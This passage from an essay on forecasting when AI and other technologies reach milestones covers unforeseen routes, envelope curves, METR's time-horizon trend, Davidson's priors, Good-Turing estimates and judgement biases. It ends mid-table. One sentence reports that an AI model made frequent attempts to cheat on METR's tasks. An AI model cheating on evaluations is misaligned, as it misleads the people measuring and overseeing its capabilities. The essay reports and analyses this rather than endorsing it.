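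Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between claiming that a particular route will work and claiming that some route will. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made an early claim of the second kind in 1983, when he predicted a "singularity", a point at which technology would transform human life beyond recognition. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he was more certain of the outcome than of the process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

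The claim that some route will work is logically weaker than the claim that a particular route will, so it starts with a higher probability. Suppose ten research ideas each have a 2% chance of reaching a milestone by some date. To argue that the fourth idea has a 50% chance, a forecaster needs evidence that multiplies its odds by 49. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is already 18%, and she can raise that to 50% with evidence that multiplies the odds by about 4.5, without saying which idea will work. But if the ideas all depend on the same unsolved problem, the chance that any of them works could be as low as 2%, and the required factor would again be 49.

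A weaker claim still needs evidence, though of a different kind. Ten years after his first prediction, Vinge listed forces he expected to drive the change, including competition, because nobody would want to be second to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini argue that people who call the transformation inevitable face a formidable burden of proof, and they contrast Vinge with Bostrom, who called it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay pointed out that human intelligence is good evidence of feasibility, because evolution produced it without understanding anything. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and expected people to get there far faster than evolution did. But an example from nature shows only that a route exists, not whether people will find one by 2040.

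Another commenter on the same essay offered evidence that does bear on the date. He argued that when researchers have new parts to work with, they can often find a useful experiment by intuition, without a clear theory. If no new parts appear for a while and people have tried most of the obvious combinations, blind search becomes less likely to succeed. AI researchers had recently gained many new parts, some of them simply by training larger models and seeing what those could do. He saw reason to expect more advances "of unspecified character" than usual for at least a few years, though not any specific advance.

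This is a better argument than a list of possible routes, and it offers an answer to Karnofsky's question about 1970 and 1990. People then may have been able to imagine a similar number of routes, but they did not have a similar supply of untried parts. New evidence could also weaken the argument. The commenter said that his estimate could start to fall if larger models stopped gaining new abilities, if they became too expensive to train, or if a year or two passed without a significant breakthrough. However, the argument supports an expectation of progress, and progress can stop short of the milestone. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the current wave was special, but thought it was "a very far cry" from being clearly on the way to AGI.

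### Evidence that no other route will work

People who ask for evidence of a route sometimes overlook the evidence their own position requires. A forecaster who knows of no other route can conclude that nobody will succeed with one by 2060 only if a successful route would probably be visible by now. That is often a fair assumption for a milestone two years away, since a working route would usually have left prototypes, papers or large orders for equipment, but not for one 40 years away. To set r close to zero at that distance, a forecaster needs a positive reason, such as an obstacle that every route would have to overcome.

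The evidence a forecaster needs therefore depends on r and the date. In the running example, an r of 2% adds 1.4 points to the year-10 forecast, and she could justify it by pointing to a well-funded field with new tools. An r of 30% adds 21 points. To defend that for year 10, she would need known alternatives with measurable progress, or a record of similar fields in which new methods went from discovery to success within a decade. An r of 30% by year 30 would need much less evidence, because it implies a success rate of only about 1.2% a year.

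## The view that a trend already includes unforeseen routes

A forecaster needs evidence about r only if her forecast leaves out other routes, and the third position holds that many forecasts include them. Suppose she extrapolates a measure of performance, such as the speed of the fastest computer. If changes of method contributed to past gains, extrapolating the trend already assumes that more such changes will come. Similarly, if she asks experts when a milestone will arrive without specifying how, their answers should cover every route. In both cases she has estimated P, the all-route forecast, rather than p. The fictional Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue made this argument when it said its model already allowed for better methods.

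In the running example, a p of 30% and an r of 10% give 37% for year 10. Suppose a forecaster gets 37% from a trend that reflects all routes, mistakes it for a route-specific forecast, and adds an r of 10%. She then gets 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.10 = 43.3%, which is about six points too high because she has counted the other routes twice.

### Envelope curves

In his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*, the physicist and economist Robert Ayres described a way to forecast performance across changes in technology. A single technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off near some physical limit, so its performance over time forms an S-shaped curve. If a new technology overtakes it, the best available performance can keep rising. *Envelope S-Curves*, a MarketingProfs guide for business forecasters, describes the envelope as the curve that connects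 the tangents of successive S-curves. A forecaster can extend that curve to predict the performance of future technologies without knowing what they will be.

Computing hardware is the usual example. The first programmable computers used relays, switches in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. The contact takes a few thousandths of a second to move, which limits how fast any relay machine can run. Vacuum tubes switch a current with no moving parts. Transistors do the same in much less space and with less power, and an integrated circuit holds many transistors on one chip.

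| Machine | Component | Additions per second | Doubling time since the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, 1941 | Relays | About 1 | |
| ENIAC, 1945 | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 | 4 months |
| IBM 7090, 1959 | Transistors | 229,000 | 2.5 years |
| Cray-1, 1976 | Integrated circuits | 80 million (peak) | 2 years |

The comparison is rough, since the machines added numbers of different lengths. But a forecaster in 1959 who drew a line from ENIAC to the IBM 7090 and extended it to 1976 would have predicted about 24 million additions per second. The Cray-1 was 3.4 times as fast, a speed her line would have reached between four and five years later. She would have come this close without any opinion about integrated circuits, which were then about a year old. A large allowance for new components would have made her forecast worse, although a small one would have improved it.

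A forecaster in 1941 would have had a record of only mechanical and relay machines, and could not have predicted from it a gain of several thousandfold in four years. A trend includes unforeseen routes only if the record is long enough to contain changes of route and the next change is about as large as the earlier ones.

The next technology may also fail to arrive. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, because no successor to the subsonic jet has taken over. People tend to draw envelope curves for technologies that did have successors, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. In a paper on whether exponential economic growth was ending, Ayres (2006) wrote that the strongest argument for continued growth was one he had made himself, that the economy's inertia makes the future more likely than not to continue past trends. This inertia is a reason to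 start from the trend, but it doesn't guarantee a replacement each time a technology levels off.

A forecaster who starts from an envelope can still adjust it. The curve already reflects the average pace at which new routes arrived in the past, so if she has evidence that they now arrive faster, she can add the difference without double counting, but she can't add the whole of r.

### METR's time horizon

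The best-known trend of this kind in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

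1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half. The formula doesn't depend on how a model works, so METR could put a model with an entirely new design on the same chart.

In January METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole record from 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. If the long trend already included unforeseen routes, extending it should have predicted the later models reasonably well. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 1,059 days later. At the slower rate, the horizon would have doubled 5.4 times by then, to about two and a half hours. In March METR (2026) gave the measured horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, which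 the slower trend would have reached about 15 months after the model's release.

This calculation starts from a single model, and other starting points give different answers:

| Starting model | Its horizon | Prediction for February 2026 at the 196-day rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.4 hours |
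| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 6.8 hours |

All four predictions are too low. A forecaster in 2023 would probably have done worse, because the 196-day rate is based on data from a period that includes the fast years she would have been trying to predict.

The measurements are imprecise, however. METR's range for the first GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and the upper end would raise the prediction to almost five hours. If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the prediction based on GPT-5. METR had also just corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. The GPT-4 figure predates that correction, though the correction changed the figures for older models less.

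A model's estimated horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve was steeper without those few failures. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions, so METR estimated the length of the rest. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. The long trend was probably too slow, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

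### What caused the acceleration

Whether this counts against the third position depends on why progress sped up. One possible cause is reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct ones. AI companies began to use it on a large scale in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. If reasoning training explains most of the acceleration, the long trend did not already include the effect of this new method.

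Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 fell far short of that. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. On his figures, reinforcement learning at most made an existing trend somewhat steeper. The gain may also have been temporary, because companies could increase spending on reasoning training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part.

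AI systems may now be speeding up the research as well. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was contributing to progress at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the figure is right, a trend can steepen without anyone finding a new route to the milestone, and a forecaster who attributed the whole change to unforeseen routes would be wrong.

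A defender of the third position could answer that the forecaster chose the wrong trend. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 89-day rate gives about 15 hours for February 2026, which is much closer to 12 than 3.4 is. But METR could measure that rate only after progress had sped up. Choosing between a long record and a recent one partly means deciding how often methods will change in future, so the forecaster still has to judge r.

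METR's series also contains only large language models, from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards. Its trend therefore reflects improvements to language models, including reasoning training, but no change of paradigm like the one in computing hardware when tubes replaced relays. Somebody who believes that language models will level off short of AGI can't use the trend to estimate how soon a replacement would come.

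METR's chart would also give little warning before the trend levelled off. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. It could fit an S-curve instead, but the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Trends in the wrong measure

By the middle of 2026, models had become too capable for METR's tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results from updated tests, which included much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's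 Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 110 days and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at the 196-day rate would have predicted tasks of only about five hours by Astra's release in September 2026. The change of tasks makes this comparison rougher than the earlier one, but the prediction is again too low.

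Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from everyday work show a similar gap. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, not a week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. But the success rates at OpenAI are also rising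 quickly, so his evidence is stronger for the claim that the chart is ahead of practice than for the claim that practice has stalled.

A trend in benchmark performance can thus include every route to a higher score and still be a poor forecast of a milestone that requires judgement. If this makes the forecaster's dates too early, leaving r out will not fix them. She needs a different measure, or an estimate of how long the milestone will take after systems beat the benchmark.

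### Experts who give only a date

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents can consider the milestone itself. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the 2023 survey, the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The question doesn't restrict the method, so the answer to it, as worded, is an estimate of P.

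But respondents may not have thought through every route before they answered. The same 2023 survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 figure for every task. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too, so the gap is hard to explain except by the wording. A forecaster can't assume that respondents deliberately allowed for unforeseen routes in the 2047 figure just because the question let them do so.

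The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, instead asked about a route when it surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Combining the two surveys is questionable, but if the remaining 24% stood for p, and P were 50% by 2047, the identity would give r = (0.50 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or 34%.

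That number is not a meaningful estimate, because the 24% is a share of respondents, not a probability. A respondent who calls success "unlikely" might mean a 5% chance or a 35% chance. The AAAI question also had no deadline, and r requires one. Finally, the two surveys used different milestones and reached different people.

Taking the two estimates from different groups of experts can be enough to produce an impossible value of r. If one group gives the named route a 60% chance by some date, and a more skeptical group gives the milestone a 40% chance by any route, the identity yields an r of −50%. The r calculated earlier for quantum computing has the same weakness, though its value looks possible.

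Even with a single sample, a forecaster has to calculate r for each person before averaging. Suppose one expert gives 80% for both p and P, which makes r zero, and another gives zero for p and 40% for P, which makes r 40%. Their average r is 20%, but calculating r from their average p and average P gives 33%. A survey could avoid this problem by asking the same people for the date twice, the second time on the assumption that scaling current methods has failed.

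In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that no forecaster should be confident of a narrow range of years when many well-informed people disagree with her. He also points out that the experts' own ranges are wide. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

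Some of that width comes from possible changes of method. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and he expects another nine years to bring major changes in AI's core technologies. A forecaster who has already widened her range to allow for such changes should not also move the whole range earlier because of them. But a wide range doesn't prove that she has considered other routes, since uncertainty about how fast language models will improve could alone make her interval as wide as Ord's.

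### A test for double counting

A forecaster can check what her forecast includes by asking how she would change it if someone proved that the named route could never reach the milestone. Any remaining probability must come from other routes.

If her forecast would drop from 30% to zero after the proof, it covered only the named route, and she still has to decide what to add for r. If it would drop from 37% to about 10%, she had already included the other routes and should add nothing. She may also have thought that 30% was her figure for the named route alone, but find that she would still give the milestone 10% after the proof. In that case, 30% was really her P, and her implied p is (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 22%.

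The remaining probability is only approximately r. A proof of impossibility is stronger evidence than a missed deadline. Researchers would turn to the alternatives at once, but the proof might also reveal an obstacle that those alternatives share.

A forecaster who relies entirely on a trend might say that she would keep her forecast at 37% even without the named route. This would mean that the other routes could reach the milestone by the same date with the same probability. For computing speed in 1945, that would have been sensible if the named route was relays, since vacuum tubes had already overtaken them. For a forecast based on METR's trend, with language models as the named route, she would have to believe that a replacement could match their progress almost immediately, and there is no example of that in the record since 2019.

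## Whether routes nobody has named can be given a probability

A forecaster whose forecast covers only the named route still needs a figure for r. For routes nobody has conceived of, she has only the claim that "something else" will work. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether such a claim can have a sensible probability.

### The catch-all problem

Using evidence to compare hypotheses requires including the possibility that all the named ones are false, or the comparison is incomplete. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, called this possibility the catch-all hypothesis in *Scientific Inference* (1970) and wanted scientists to stay open to it. But it makes no definite predictions, so to work out how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, a scientist would have to average over theories nobody has written down.

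Suppose a forecaster asks which hardware will be the first to break RSA-2048. She gives superconducting circuits 45%, neutral atoms 45% and something else 10%. Then the leading superconducting laboratories report that their error rates have stopped falling. She judges that this news had a 20% chance of appearing if superconducting circuits will be first, and an 80% chance if neutral atoms will be. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.09 and 0.36, so she now considers neutral atoms four times as likely as superconducting circuits. But she has no idea how likely the news was if something else will be first. If she puts that chance at zero, the probability of something else falls to 0%, and if she puts it at 100%, the probability rises to 18%.

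Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), thought that nobody could supply the missing figure without predicting the course of science. He suggested comparing named theories only with each other, because the catch-all drops out of the ratio between them. In the example, the ratio is four to one whatever the missing figure is. That ratio is enough for an investor choosing between two kinds of hardware, but a forecaster wants the probability that at least one route succeeds, so she can't leave the catch-all out.

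Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that history gives good reason to take unconceived alternatives seriously. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and their successors have then accepted a very different one that the earlier evidence supported just as well. In one of his cases, heredity, Charles Darwin supposed that a parent's organs shed particles, which collect and form the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Critics reply that there are now many more scientists and that they search more thoroughly, so the old failures may be a poor guide. Even if Stanford is right that alternatives exist, his argument doesn't show when anyone will find them.

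Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), ask how a reasonable person should deal with possibilities she knows she hasn't thought of. Some economists have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which says that when she does think of a new possibility, she should give it some probability without changing the relative odds of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner had said she would be working, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are simply good friends, so the odds among the old explanations have changed.

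When a physicist publishes a new design for a quantum computer, a forecaster can't always just give it part of the probability she reserved for unnamed routes. If the design relies on a technique that would also improve neutral-atom machines, the relative odds of neutral atoms and superconducting circuits change too. The probability she reserves is therefore provisional, and she may have to rework the whole forecast when somebody names a new route.

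In one way, however, the forecaster's task is easier than that of the scientist, who needs to know how well an unknown theory fits the evidence. The forecaster needs to know how often a certain kind of event happens, and she can count past events even if nobody could have described them in advance.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made an estimate of this kind for AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

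Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening on each occasion, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If the event has failed to happen n times in a row, its chance of happening on the next occasion is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the next 16 years.

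Davidson rejected the 20% because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. He therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/m. In his preferred version, the chance of success after n failed years is 1/(m + n), so the chance of one more failure is (m + n − 1)/(m + n). The chance of k more failures in a row is

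(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). The probability of success within k years is therefore

1 − (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1)

With m = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, this comes to 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. With m = 2 it gives Laplace's 20% again.

The result depends mostly on m. Davidson chose m = 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, with a median time of 75 years. Since that list contained only successes, he settled on a more cautious 25% chance within the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1 in 300. For comparison, mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of settling a notable open conjecture in any year. Davidson thought any first-year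 chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable, and those two values give 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036.

The 64 years of failure matter much less. At m = 300, they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving by 2036 therefore can't justify this just by the fact that researchers have been trying since 1956. They must also believe that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

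Counting attempts in calendar years leaves out how fast a field is growing, so Davidson also tried two other measures of effort. The first counts each 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI as an attempt. He assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3% for American research as a whole, so attempts were coming faster than in a typical field and his estimate rose to 8%. The second counts each 1% increase in the most computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so there would be many attempts in the years up to 2036. This measure gave 15%, partly because he put half the weight on the view that failures before computers approached the power of the brain were not real tests.

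| What counts as one attempt | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine the measures, he gave each a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight on the versions that had made AGI before 2020 look likely. His final estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The estimate fell to 4.6% when he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

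A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut first attempt at AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argued that the division into years is only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might take, and he did not think that research consists of separate attempts. If a forecaster fixes the chance of success in the first 20 years at, say, 10%, it makes almost no difference whether she counts in years or months. This answers the objection about separate attempts, but she still has to choose the 10%, and Davidson called his own arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak.

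AGI may also need several separate breakthroughs, as Benson-Tilsen believes. Davidson tested this by requiring two independent achievements instead of one, while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. This raised the estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 achievements raised it to 6.9%. Requiring more achievements makes early success less likely, which moves probability from the first decades to later ones. But the calculation assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. If several are missing, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, the estimate would be lower.

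Davidson's 8% covers every route to AGI, so a forecaster who used it as r would count the named route twice. Even if she gives the named route no chance, 8% is too high for r, because part of it reflects the possibility that this route would work.

She could instead apply the formula to the alternatives alone. Suppose researchers have spent 20 years looking for other routes without success, and the deadline is ten years away. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100, r is 1 − 119/129, or 7.8%. If it was 1 in 50, r is 12.7%, and if it was 1 in 500, r is 1.9%. The formula accounts for the years of failure, but it doesn't determine which first-year chance is right. The result is also only a starting probability, because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence.

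### Estimating the share of new kinds

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a different method in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before.

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only specimens of their species. The rule puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 12/100. To see why, imagine removing each butterfly in turn and checking whether the other 99 include its species. The check fails for 12 butterflies, so each of those would have been a new species if the naturalist had caught it last. She can make this estimate without knowing anything about the species she has yet to find.

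A forecaster can do the same with past milestones, treating each kind of route as a species. If she lists 20 milestones and six came from kinds of route that appear only once, the rule gives a 30% chance that the next milestone will come from a kind not on the list.

That 30% is a share of successes, so it isn't r. It is the chance that a new kind of route will be responsible for the next milestone, whenever that milestone arrives. To turn it into a forecast with a date, the forecaster can use the constant success rates from the earlier calculation of median dates. Suppose that the named route is of a familiar kind, that no other familiar kind has any prospect of success, and that p is 30%. The named route's yearly rate multiplied by the number of years is then −ln(1 − 0.30), or 0.357. If this is 70% of the total for all routes, the total is 0.357/0.70 = 0.510, and the all-route forecast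 is

1 − e^(−0.510) = 39.9%

New kinds account for the other 0.153 of the total, so r is 1 − e^(−0.153), or 14%. If the forecaster had mistaken the 30% for r, she would have got 51%.

| Share of past milestones whose kind of route appears once | r, if p is 30% | All-route forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 51% |

The share depends heavily on how she sorts the milestones. If she files 20 AI milestones under "software", no kind appears only once and the share is zero. If she counts every new neural network design as its own kind, nearly all of them appear only once and the share approaches 100%. Biologists have fairly settled standards for what counts as a species, but a forecaster has to set her own. Her categories also have to match the boundary she drew around the named route, or she will count some changes of method twice.

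The rule also assumes that the next milestone will come from the same process as the earlier ones. It will overestimate the share if the forecaster took her list from popular histories of technology, which favor surprising breakthroughs, or if the field was young then and has since settled on one method. It will underestimate the share if researchers have recently gained many new tools. With only 20 milestones, chance alone could easily have produced three or nine unique kinds instead of six.

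The 14% also includes known alternatives that have not yet reached a milestone, such as neutral atoms. If those account for 8%, the chance that an unconceived route succeeds when everything else fails is just under 7%. The named route may itself be of a new kind, as any quantum computer arguably would be for codebreaking. In that case it belongs to the 30% rather than the 70%, and the calculation doesn't apply. Even a forecaster who avoids these problems needs a good record of how past milestones were reached, which is hard to compile.

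### Causes missing from a list

Most forecasters use neither method. They think of the routes that might work and then judge how much probability to leave for everything else. Psychologists have studied how well people make this judgement on more ordinary problems.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a tree with three of the branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the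 total that people with the full tree gave the three missing branches.

| Tree that students saw | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share students gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism removed | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems removed | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. When the tree omitted the starting system, ignition and vandalism, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics did better than students, but they still raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. Asking people to consider what the tree had left out only partly improved their estimates.

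These results suggest that a forecaster who concentrates on one route will leave too little probability for the rest, which is an argument for a larger r. But they don't show how much larger it should be. Students gave the last branch about a third of its proper share, but it would be wrong to triple r on that basis. Everyone in the experiment knew that the car had failed, so the shares had to add up to 100%, whereas every route to a milestone may fail. The missing causes were also familiar, and participants would have recognized them at once. A forecaster can't recognize an undiscovered route in this way, and she has no full tree to compare her forecast with.

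Later studies found the same bias and tried to explain it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't allow fully for the missing branches. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: that people don't think of causes they can't see, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust that the tree is complete.

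These explanations have different consequences for a forecast. If people don't think of the missing causes, r will be too small. If they are unsure how to classify a cause, they may have put it under a branch that is still on the tree. A forecaster who does this with routes may be right to give r a small value, because she has already counted some new methods under p. Trust in the tree is more of a problem for readers of a published forecast than for the forecaster, since readers may assume that an expert has considered everything important.

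### How listing cases raises the total

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation of why the form of a list changes people's estimates. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). If A consists of two cases, A₁ and A₂, then mentioning them can increase its support, and judging them separately can increase it further:

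s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who considered natural causes as a whole put them at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate for the whole was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes totaled 53%. Together, the separate estimates add up to 126%, so at least some of them must be too high.

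Participants might have assumed that the researchers listed certain causes because they were common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have that many children. People could not take a digit from their own telephone number as a hint from the researchers, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

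As with the fault trees, physicians in one study gave less probability to the leftover category when its contents weren't named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient with abdominal pain to two groups of physicians. One group saw two possible diagnoses and gave 50% to "none of the above". The other group saw the same two diagnoses and three more, and gave a total of 69% to the three additions and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

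According to support theory, a forecaster who builds r from a list of imagined routes can set it too high. If she thinks of five and gives each an independent 5% chance, r comes to 23%, although she might have said 10% if asked whether any new route would work. The same problem affects Kokotajlo's 80% for a point of no return, because he judged six ways of reaching it separately. The theory implies that he would probably have given a lower figure if he had judged them together. His figure would probably have been lower still if he had also listed ways AI progress could stall, because describing the alternative in more detail makes the main hypothesis seem less likely.

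Support theory implies that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%. A forecaster might therefore give a 10% chance that an unforeseen route will succeed and, when asked separately, a 75% chance that none will, which leaves 15 points unaccounted for.

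Examples can also lower an estimate, which is the opposite of the effect Tversky and Koehler described. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that mentioning unusual examples of a category lowered people's estimate for the whole category, while mentioning typical ones made no difference. In these comparisons, people judged the category as a whole instead of adding up separate estimates. So a forecaster who illustrates "other routes to AGI" with brain emulation and genetic selection may end up with a smaller r than if she had given no examples.

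A forecaster can partly protect herself by choosing a total for r before she lists any routes, preferably from a record of past milestones. She can then divide it between the routes she can name and the ones she can't. If the named routes use up the whole total, she should check whether she has overestimated each of them before she raises it.

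## Unforeseen obstacles and routes that fail together

A forecaster who allows for routes she hasn't thought of should also allow for obstacles she hasn't thought of. The two may cancel in a particular case and leave her forecast unchanged, but nothing guarantees it. Some obstacles block the routes she hasn't thought of as well as the ones she has.

An obstacle specific to the named route lowers p without affecting the alternatives. For example, if material defects kept error rates high in superconducting circuits, neutral-atom machines would not have the same problem. A shared obstacle lowers both p and r. Every large quantum computer will need error correction that keeps working as the machine grows, and if that turned out to be impossible beyond a certain size, every type of hardware would fail.

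In the running example, suppose that allowing for unforeseen obstacles cuts p from 30% to 20% by year 10 and from 60% to 45% by year 30. To bring the ten-year forecast back to 30%, r must be (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 12.5%. To restore the forecaster's 37% for all routes, r must be 21%. The table uses the earlier assumption that r is 10% by year 10 and rises to 27% by year 30.

| | Year 10 | Year 30 |
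|---|---|---|
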